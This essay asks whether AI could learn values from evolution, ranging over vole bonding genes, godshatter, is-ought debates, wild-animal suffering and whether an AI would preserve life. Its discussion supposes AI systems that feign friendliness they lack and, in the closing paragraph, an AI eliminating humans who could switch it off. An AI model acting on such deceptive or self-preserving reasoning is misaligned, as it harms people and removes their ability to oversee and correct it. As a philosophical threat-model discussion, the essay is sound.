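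The receptor does seem to affect how quickly voles bond and how females treat strange males. *Oxytocin receptor controls promiscuity and development in prairie voles* (Sharma, Berendzen and colleagues, 2025) tested voles after shorter periods together. Normal females preferred their partner after six hours and normal males after five days, but voles without the receptor did not. The difference was gone after a day together for females and a week for males. Even after bonding, females without the receptor were friendlier to strange males than normal females were. The groups were small, but preferring a partner and rejecting strangers seem to be partly separate.

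All this makes it hard to infer an attachment from a genome. The V1a receptor gene is more than 99% identical in the vole species that Lim and colleagues compared, but it is active in different parts of the brain. Removing a receptor for life can have a different effect from blocking it for a few hours, perhaps because the brain compensates as it develops. Someone who had only the DNA sequence would need to know a great deal about vole brains to predict that the animal will huddle with its partner.

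### Many drives in place of one goal

Selection produced many motives besides pair bonding. In *Thou Art Godshatter*, Yudkowsky writes that selection's single standard, inclusive fitness, splintered into "a thousand shards of desire". People want food, sex and status, but also music, variety and the solution to a puzzle. Yudkowsky contrasts them with an imaginary species that cares only about fitness. Its members would eat only because they had worked out that eating leads to descendants, and would investigate things only when they expected the knowledge to help them reproduce. Grandmothers would look after children, then kill themselves once they were using more resources than they contributed.

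Yudkowsky thinks such a species is possible in principle, and that humans have separate drives mainly because evolution couldn't redesign the whole brain at once. Miller disagrees, arguing that a brain that tried to calculate its own fitness would do worse because the feedback comes too late and is too unreliable. An animal that mates with a close relative may have weak offspring years later, and many insects die before their young hatch. No individual could learn from this to avoid mating with relatives, but selection can still favour an inborn reluctance to do so because it acts over many generations. Separate drives may also be harder for rivals to exploit than one general estimate of fitness.

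Miller's explanation seems better for most animals, and Yudkowsky's is more plausible for humans, who can learn from other people's experience that inbreeding is harmful. Both imply that we can't recover human values by working out what selection favoured and treating it as the underlying goal. For example, love of music may be a by-product of other abilities, but that doesn't make people love music any less.

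### Why people have real friends

Friendship is one of the drives that people would most like an AI to share. In the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares explain why humans evolved to care about their friends rather than just pretend to. Human ancestors did better if others saw them as good friends, which they could achieve by being good friends or by pretending when it helped. Pretending well takes a detailed understanding of what others know and when they will find out the truth. A small genome can't hold a complete guide to lying, and human ancestors needed to seem honest before they were clever enough to judge when a lie was safe. Genes for caring about friends were simpler, so those evolved instead.

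Gradient descent can store a vast number of conversational patterns, so it has much less need for the simple solution of actually being friendly. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore expect it to produce AI systems that act friendly in the situations they were trained on without being friendly. A model can learn to predict what a loyal friend would write without becoming one, they argue, just as it can predict what drunk people write without being drunk. They also don't think that training AI systems in a simulated tribe of hunter-gatherers would help. They wouldn't expect evolution to produce human values again if it reran from around the jellyfish stage, and they think biologists are probably still missing at least one vital cause of what happened among primates.

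Genome size can explain only part of this. Lions have a genome of similar size, and male lions kill their rivals' cubs, as Yudkowsky and Soares themselves mention. Small genomes can also encode some deceptions. Females of some firefly species imitate the flashes of another species' females and eat the males that respond. Human friendship probably also required long lives in small groups, where people could choose their companions and remember who had let them down. The economist Robert Frank argued in 1988 that real feelings are useful in such groups because they are hard to fake, so others trust people who have them.

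A small genome also doesn't stop a brain from learning to lie. Most children can lie by the age of four, and adults have decades to practise, yet many adults still care about their friends. On Byrnes's account, this is because innate reactions keep making a friend's happiness rewarding, however good the person becomes at deception. If that is right, the continuing reward may matter more than the size of the genome.

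Yudkowsky and Soares are right that predicting friendly text isn't the same as being friendly, and that an AI has more room than a genome for learned pretence. Gradient descent might still produce real concern for people, but friendly behaviour in training is weak evidence of it, because several kinds of system could behave that way. Engineers could force a network through a small code, as the genomic bottleneck experiments did, but this might make an AI consistent without making it kind, and those experiments tested skills such as recognising digits.

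### Copying how genes keep brains in line

Miller is more hopeful about learning from evolution, and proposes that AI researchers study how genes came to control brains far more capable than the genes themselves. Brains can see, plan and react within seconds, which genes can't do. Miller compares this to people trying to direct a superintelligent AI. When animals first evolved brains that could learn from rewards, more than 500 million years ago, nothing guaranteed that those rewards would help them survive and reproduce. An animal whose brain rewarded it for approaching predators would have learned to approach them more often, and been eaten. Selection removed such animals and kept those whose rewards led them towards food and mates.

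Miller concludes that engineers shouldn't look for one master goal. Animals have separate systems for finding food, avoiding disease, choosing mates and caring for young, and each has its own safeguards. Engineers might likewise treat an AI's resistance to hackers as a problem like immunity, and its willingness to share electricity and computing power as one like food sharing. For a household robot that looks after children, they could borrow from the way some animals help raise others' young.

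Separate drives still have to produce one decision. Byrnes replies that someone choosing between television and the gym ends up doing one or the other, so something in the brain has to weigh hunger, tiredness and everything else together. An AI with well-designed drives could still behave badly if it weighed them badly.

Miller also warns that evolution reached its results through an enormous number of failures, and that we see only the survivors. People may not get many attempts with a superintelligent AI. Byrnes doesn't think the failures show that the problem is hard, because evolution solves easy problems by trial and error too.

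A bigger difficulty is that genes and brains depend on each other. A brain that leads its owner to starve dies too, along with the genes that built it, but an AI that stopped caring about people could keep running as long as it had power and spare parts. Genes also control brains only loosely, as contraception shows. So Miller's proposal is more useful as a source of designs for particular drives than as evidence that control will work. Byrnes's research is useful in a similar way, since it aims to describe human social instincts precisely enough for engineers to build something like them into an AI.

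### What each kind of data can tell an AI

A model trained on genomes learns which sequences tend to work. It might predict that a mutation would disable the V1a receptor, and might even design a new receptor that works. But its training data leave out behaviour, so they don't connect the receptor with huddling or show that losing a partner matters to a vole. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Human Genome's Tangled Physicality May Confound AI* (2026) describes the genome as neither a blueprint nor an algorithm, which is another reason not to expect it to contain a list of values.

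Records of behaviour are much closer to preferences. Lim and colleagues learned which female a male preferred by timing how long he huddled with each. Researchers can also measure how much an animal will give up for something. In 2001 Georgia Mason and colleagues let farmed mink push through weighted doors to reach different resources, and the mink worked hardest for a pool of water. When the researchers blocked the pool, the animals' stress hormones rose about as much as when they went without food. Someone could learn this from a mink genome only if they could already predict how mink behave.

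Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann proved in 2018 that behaviour alone can't separate what an agent wants from how well it pursues it, even if one prefers the simplest explanation. Someone who loses a game of chess, for example, may have played badly or lost on purpose. Observers have to add assumptions, such as that people rarely try to lose. Those assumptions are often reasonable for humans, because we know other humans well, but nobody knows whether a tick has preferences at all.

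Human text is the only one of these sources in which people state their values outright. They write about what they want, regret and think others owe them, so a language model can learn concepts such as fairness without inferring them from behaviour. But people also exaggerate, follow fashion and describe themselves as better than they are, so text is most reliable when it matches what they do.

Much of what people write about values comes from culture, which affects even simple perception. In the 1960s Marshall Segall and colleagues showed people in 16 societies an illusion in which two equal lines seem to differ in length. American students saw the lines as equal only when one was about a fifth longer, while San foragers in the Kalahari weren't fooled. Moral views can also change faster than genes. Slavery was legal in much of the world in 1800, and today no country's law recognises the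 ownership of people, though human genomes have hardly changed in those eight or so generations. Innate reactions such as sympathy probably helped abolitionists to persuade others, but people had the same reactions during the centuries when most of them accepted slavery. If a model learns from text that slavery is wrong, it learns this mainly from the people who argued about it.

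## Should an AI pursue what evolution favours or protect what it has produced?

An AI could learn what people and animals care about without having any reason to act on it. Some people look for that reason in evolution. They suggest either that an AI should pursue what selection favours, such as the survival and spread of a lineage, or that it should protect what selection has produced, including species, ecosystems and individual animals. These aims can conflict. In 1918 black rats from a stranded ship reached Lord Howe Island, off Australia. The rats survived and spread, as selection favours, but within about twenty years five kinds of bird that lived nowhere else had died out.

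### Nature as a guide

Herbert Spencer, the English philosopher who coined the phrase "survival of the fittest" in 1864, thought evolution had a moral direction. In *The Data of Ethics* (1879), he argued that behaviour evolves along with bodies. A microscopic animal swims at random until something eats it, while an elephant finds food, avoids danger and lives much longer. Spencer called conduct good to the extent that it is more evolved, meaning that it makes life longer and fuller for individuals, their offspring and their fellows. He expected human evolution to end in peaceful cooperation, but he opposed state aid to the poor, partly because it kept alive people who would otherwise have died.

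An AI that adopted Spencer's standard would rely on a trend that selection doesn't guarantee. *Sacculina*, a relative of barnacles that lives inside crabs, descends from animals with legs and a gut. The adult has lost both without becoming less fit.

The philosopher Philippa Foot gave a more careful account in *Natural Goodness* (2001). She started from how we judge plants and animals by the standards of their own kind. An oak needs deep roots, so an oak with shallow roots is defective. Wolves hunt in packs, so a wolf that eats without joining the hunt is defective too. Humans need to be able to trust each other, and Foot concluded that a person who breaks promises whenever it pays is defective in much the same way. Her standard wasn't reproductive success. She separated the part a trait plays in a species' life today from the history of how it spread, and she didn't think choosing to have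 no children was a defect.

Foot's method has trouble with male lions, which often kill a rival's cubs when they take over a pride. This is normal for lions, so a male that spared the cubs might count as defective. If violence towards outsiders turned out to be equally normal for humans, it would seem to count as good by the same method. Foot could answer that humans, unlike lions, can ask whether they have good reasons for what they do, but her standard would then rest largely on reason instead of nature. Her account also gives little guidance to an AI, which belongs to no species with a characteristic way of life.

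Other philosophers hold that species and ecosystems have value. Aldo Leopold, an American forester and ecologist, proposed a "land ethic" in *A Sand County Almanac* (1949), under which an action is right if it tends to preserve the integrity, stability and beauty of the community of living things. In the 1980s Holmes Rolston argued that a species is a form of life that has kept itself going for a very long time, and that destroying it is worse than killing its last members, because no more can ever be born.

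Rolston accepted what this implies for individuals. In the winter of 1981–82 an eye infection blinded many bighorn sheep in Yellowstone National Park. Park officials let the disease run its course, and more than half the herd died. Rolston defended the decision, arguing that such pain helps the herd adapt to its surroundings. Tom Regan, a philosopher of animal rights, called views that sacrifice individuals for the whole "environmental fascism". Leopold's followers reply that duties to the land add to our duties to people and don't replace them. But it is hard to say what the integrity of an ecosystem consists of, because selection rarely acts on whole ecosystems.

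The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Biodiversity Preservation* discusses another argument for protecting species, which begins with individual organisms. Paul Taylor argued in 1986 that every living thing can do well or badly, and so has a good of its own. If every life is valuable, and a variety of good things is better than more of the same, then a world with more species is better than one with fewer. Critics ask why a tapeworm's interests should count at all. Defenders ask why human interests should count for more, since the usual answers, such as language and reason, are traits in which humans happen to excel. That is a fair question about human superiority, but it doesn't show that a tapeworm's interests count. Many animals, such as mice, can probably feel pain, which gives us a reason to care about them that may not apply to tapeworms.

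### From "is" to "ought"

In 1893 the biologist Thomas Henry Huxley, Darwin's best-known defender, gave a lecture at Oxford called *Evolution and Ethics*. *Evolution and Ethics, Revisited*, in The New Atlantis, calls it the classic case against social Darwinism, the use of natural selection as a model for society. Huxley accepted that moral feelings had evolved, but pointed out that immoral ones had too. Thieves and murderers, he said, "follow nature just as much as the philanthropist". He also thought the phrase "survival of the fittest" misled people, because "fittest" sounds like "best". If the northern hemisphere grew cold enough, the fittest plants there might be lichens and microscopic algae. He concluded that societies make moral progress by combating the struggle for existence, through laws and customs that help as many people as possible to survive.

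The critic Leslie Stephen replied to Huxley within months in *Ethics and the Struggle for Existence*, fearing that humanity would lose a fight against the rest of nature. The philosopher John Dewey made a better objection in an 1898 essay also called *Evolution and Ethics*. He argued that a gardener who protects delicate plants from weeds is using some natural forces to control others, not fighting nature as such. He added that because humans live in societies, being fit includes being able to cooperate. Dewey was right that kindness and law are as natural as theft, but this strengthens Huxley's main point. If everything people do is natural, they can't decide what to do by asking what is natural.

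David Hume had described the underlying difficulty in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1740). Hume complained that writers on morality describe how things are and then suddenly begin to say how they ought to be, without explaining the change. For example:

1. Selection favours parents who care more for their own children than for other people's.
2. Therefore parents ought to care more for their own children.

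The conclusion follows only if we add that people ought to do what selection favours. That is a moral claim that no study of evolution could establish. If it were true, healthy men would also be obliged to father hundreds of children through sperm banks.

G. E. Moore attacked Spencer in *Principia Ethica* (1903). He argued that if "good" meant "more evolved", anyone who understood the words would know that more evolved conduct is good, just as they know that bachelors are unmarried. But people can understand both expressions and still wonder whether more evolved conduct is good, so Moore concluded that goodness is a different property. He called defining goodness as a natural property a "naturalistic fallacy".

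Naturalists, who think that moral facts are a kind of natural fact, reply that Moore showed only that the words differ in meaning. People could once sensibly wonder whether water was H₂O, and it is. Goodness might likewise turn out to be some natural property. This is a good answer to Moore, but it doesn't show that Spencer was right. Chemists had evidence that water is H₂O, because that composition explains how water boils, freezes and dissolves salt. Nobody has comparable evidence that goodness is fitness, and many of the acts people admire most, such as dying to save a stranger's child, lower the fitness of whoever performs them.

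Foot replied that some facts are already evaluations. If oaks need deep roots and a particular oak has shallow ones, it is a poor oak, and we seem to need no extra moral premise to conclude this. Even if Foot is right, knowing that the oak is doing badly does not by itself give an AI a reason to water it.

### Did evolution mislead us about value?

Facts about evolution might undermine moral claims even if they can't establish them. *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (Street, 2006) makes an argument of this kind against realists, who hold that some things are good or bad independently of anyone's attitudes. Most people think they have more reason to help their own children than strangers, and that they should return favours. Creatures with the opposite tendencies would have left few descendants.

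Street argues that selection acted on simple tendencies, such as a chimpanzee's inclination to help another that has groomed it, and that these tendencies influenced the moral beliefs people later formed. She doesn't claim that selection acted directly on those beliefs, which depend heavily on culture and upbringing. If humans had evolved to be more like lions, men might often feel they ought to kill other men's children, and the mothers might not blame them.

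Realists therefore have to explain how selection relates to the truth about value. If there is no relation, following our evolved tendencies is like setting off for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides steer the boat. We would arrive only by luck, so most of our beliefs about value would probably be false. Street argues that reflection can't solve this problem, because people can test a judgement about value only against other such judgements, which selection has also influenced.

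Alternatively, realists can say that selection favoured ancestors who recognised truths about value, just as it favoured fast cheetahs. Street offers a simpler explanation, which is that people who believe they should help their children do help them, and this alone is enough to spread the tendency. The tendency works like the reflex that pulls a hand away from a hot surface, which is useful without being true or false. Street concludes that value depends on the attitudes of creatures that value things.

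*Rescuing Tracking Theories of Morality* (Artiga, 2015) defends the view that our moral attitudes track moral facts. Skarsaune's *Darwin and Moral Realism* defends realism without relying on that view. Skarsaune argues that if pleasure is usually good for whoever feels it and pain usually bad, then selection made food, company and the welfare of people's children good by making people enjoy them. The enjoyment also led people to believe that these things were good, so the beliefs were true even though nobody's ancestors had to detect any moral facts. If pleasure isn't usually good, Skarsaune adds, many or most of our beliefs about value are false anyway, and realists can admit it.

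Some evolved tendencies, such as treating outsiders worse than members of one's own group, don't fit this account. Skarsaune thinks they influence people's beliefs less, since many people reject them on reflection. Street could still ask why we should trust the belief that pleasure is good, which selection would have given us whether or not it was true. Skarsaune shows that realism and evolution are compatible, but doesn't give someone who doubts that pleasure is good any new reason to believe it.

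Neither of these views would justify an AI in pursuing fitness. If Street is right, value comes from creatures' attitudes, and hardly any creature cares about its fitness. On Skarsaune's view, pleasure and pain matter, and fitness matters only to the extent that it affects them. Either way, the AI would have to consider how life goes for the creatures evolution has produced.

### A million eggs

Suppose a fish lays a million eggs during her life and the population neither grows nor shrinks. On average, two of her offspring survive to breed, replacing her and her mate, and the other 999,998 die first. *Population dynamics and animal suffering* (Animal Ethics, 2023) explains that in every stable population, an average of one offspring per parent reaches adulthood. Deer, moose and sheep lose far fewer young, but their young also often die at higher rates than adults.

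Horta (2010) concludes in *Debunking the Idyllic View of Natural Processes* that suffering in the wild vastly outweighs happiness, because most animals starve or are eaten soon after they come into existence. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *The Importance of Wild-Animal Suffering*, species that have very many young lose almost all of them within days or weeks. Horta argues that anyone who cares about animals should therefore want people to intervene in nature.

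The conclusion depends on how much each early death hurts. Suppose each of the two surviving fish has three good years. There are 499,999 early deaths for each survivor, so suffering and happiness would balance if every fish that died young suffered for about 190 seconds, as intensely as the survivors enjoyed their lives. If only one in a hundred of the young lived long enough to feel anything, each of those would have to suffer for more than five hours.

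Many of the young probably feel nothing. An egg eaten on its first day has no brain, and nobody knows whether newly hatched fish are conscious. A larva swallowed whole by a bigger fish may die within seconds. The survivors may also enjoy their lives more than a list of dangers suggests. In 1995 the economist Yew-Kwang Ng published a mathematical argument that evolution tends to produce more suffering than enjoyment. In 2019 Ng and Zach Groff reported an error in it and found that the corrected model could give either more suffering or more enjoyment.

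So the arithmetic shows that a healthy population is no evidence of good lives, though it doesn't show that wild animals' lives are bad overall. The fish population is a success by selection's standard. Stability is part of what Leopold valued, and the population could be just as stable if all the young that die did so in agony.

This makes "protect nature" an ambiguous instruction. Rolston would leave the blind sheep alone, and Horta would treat them. An AI that protected ecosystems as they are would also protect whatever suffering they contain. An AI that only wanted to minimise animal suffering might do something worse and leave no animals alive, because that is the surest way to end their suffering.

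### Living things as data

Even an AI that accepted none of these moral views might preserve living things because it could learn from them. Conservationists have long made a similar argument to people. In a 1985 passage quoted by Today in Science History, the Harvard biologist E. O. Wilson wrote that a species of beetle or moss is "richer in information than a Caravaggio painting". Wilson's *The Current State of Biological Diversity* (1988) adds that the DNA in a single mouse cell, printed as ordinary text, would roughly fill all fifteen editions of the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*. In Time's *The Death of Birth*, the biologist Daniel Janzen compares extinction to nations burning their libraries without looking at what is in them.

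Australia's gastric-brooding frogs are an example of such a loss. The females swallowed their fertilised eggs and raised the young in their stomachs, which stopped producing acid during brooding. Researchers hoped this would help them treat stomach ulcers, but both species disappeared in the 1980s before anyone had fully worked out how the frogs stopped the acid.

In October 2008, several readers debated whether an AI would preserve what evolution has produced, in the comments under Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *On Doing the Impossible*. One argued that a superintelligence would probably favour conservation, because nature contains the results of quadrillions of successful experiments in molecular nanotechnology, which are useful for any goal. Another, Tiiba, guessed that an AI could redo all those experiments within three days, or within nanoseconds if it had a computer the size of Jupiter.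 In reply, a commenter argued that real experiments take time, especially when each depends on the one before, and that collecting existing results is much less work, but conceded that an AI might eventually replace DNA and proteins with something else and lose interest in most of the old biosphere.

No computer that people know how to build could come close to repeating evolution in three days. Cotra's estimate of 10⁴¹ operations would require nearly 4 × 10³⁵ per second, even without the chemistry. But an AI with a particular question wouldn't need to repeat all of evolution. To design an enzyme, it could use a model like EDEN to propose candidates and test a few hundred. EDEN's reliance on natural sequences supports using evolution's existing results, but those sequences were files, which an AI can keep without keeping the organisms.

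### What a copied genome leaves out

Wilson guessed that there are between 5 and 30 million species. If there are 10 million, with an average of 3 billion letters of DNA each, one genome from every species would fill 7.5 million gigabytes, or about 250 large hard disks. Storing the variation within species would take more space, but members of a species share most of their DNA, so an AI could store only the differences.

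Wilson later warned in *Biodiversity Research Requires More Boots on the Ground* that even an entire genome reveals relatively little about an organism's body and behaviour, and even less about its role in an ecosystem. In 2013 an Australian team announced that it had put cell nuclei from frozen specimens of the extinct gastric-brooding frog into the eggs of another species. Some of the eggs began to develop, but the embryos died within days. Although the team had the frog's DNA, it still couldn't observe how the frog's stomach stopped producing acid.

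Animals also pass on some information without DNA. Bighorn sheep migrate with the seasons to find fresh plants, and in 2018 Brett Jesmer and colleagues reported evidence that the sheep learn this from each other. When wildlife managers moved sheep to new areas, fewer than one in ten migrated at first, and the herds took decades to develop the habit. If a herd died out and someone recreated it from frozen cells, the new sheep wouldn't know the old routes.

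An AI could also record much of this by tracking and filming the animals for as long as it needed. The gaps in genomes therefore give it a reason to study animals before they disappear, but not necessarily to keep them forever. If every decade it learned half of what remained, less than a thousandth would be left to learn after a century, while the land and water the animals use would be worth as much to it as before.

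Living populations keep producing information that no archive contains as they evolve. Bacteria will adapt to new antibiotics, for example, and plants to a warmer climate. But the amount of new information varies greatly between organisms. Under the limit on how much information selection can add, 10,000 elephants with modest differences in fitness would gain fewer than six bits a year, because their generations last roughly 25 years. A billion bacteria could gain up to 7 million bits in a generation, which can take less than an hour.

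The number of bits doesn't measure how useful they are, and a single mutation can matter a lot to medicine. Still, an AI seeking new results from evolution would have more reason to keep flasks of microbes than herds of elephants. People also produce information by thinking and writing, but nobody knows how much of it a far more capable AI would find useful.

### Keeping animals without caring about them

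People have faced a similar decision about the smallpox virus. Vaccination wiped out the disease by 1980, but two laboratories, one in the United States and one in Russia, still keep samples. After scientists sequenced the virus in the 1990s, many argued for destroying the samples. Governments have repeatedly postponed this, partly because researchers want live virus for testing drugs and vaccines. The original can therefore still be valuable after it has been completely sequenced. But as far as anyone knows, the virus survives only in those two laboratories, and keeping frozen samples may be enough to preserve something for its information.

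Collecting information from animals can be cruel. In the 1950s and 1960s the psychologist Harry Harlow took infant monkeys from their mothers and kept some of them in isolation for months. Psychologists learned a lot about attachment from the results, but the experiments left the monkeys severely disturbed. An AI that valued animals only as data would have reasons to run such experiments and no reason of its own to stop. It would also have little use for an animal that closely resembled one it had already studied.

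The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares protecting nature for purely practical reasons to a government keeping its citizens healthy only because healthy people bring in more revenue. Such a government would have no reason to protect people who are too old or weak to be productive. Many endangered species are in the same position, because they now play only a marginal role in their ecosystems, and fairly simple systems such as salt marshes and farmland provide many of the services people want from nature. Similarly, an AI that protected humans only as a source of data might decide that it didn't need all of them.

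### The wish to preserve nature

Humans sometimes protect species for no practical reason, and some people hope that an AI would protect humans in the same way. Yudkowsky and Soares argue against this hope in *Won't AI want to keep us happy and healthy for the sake of ecological preservation*, another online supplement to their book. They regard the wish to preserve nature as a drive that humans happen to have, and expect an AI to end up with strange desires instead.

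Even if an AI shared the wish, they argue, people might not like the result, because humans protect the parts of nature that appeal to their other values. They campaign for pandas, while giant earwigs and gastric-brooding frogs die out with little notice. Many people would happily eliminate the mosquitoes that carry malaria. With better technology, they might also alter screwworm flies, whose larvae eat living animals, so that the larvae caused less pain. An AI might similarly preserve humans but remove loneliness or music, because it found them as abhorrent as we find the screwworm's way of life.

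This is a strong reply to people who expect an AI to act like a conservationist. But it doesn't answer the argument about data, which requires only that an AI have some use for biology, and it doesn't show that preserving life would require an AI to give up too much. The Earth receives less than one two-billionth of the sun's light, so an AI that could collect the rest would lose very little by leaving the planet alone, and even a weak preference for preserving life might be enough to make it do so.

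Preserving life would take a much larger share of the AI's resources early on, when it had only the Earth's land, metals and power stations. Humans, unlike forests, could also switch it off or build a rival at that stage, so even an AI that wanted to preserve life in general might see a reason to get rid of them. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that developers who want people to lead flourishing lives will probably have to build an AI that cares about human flourishing specifically.
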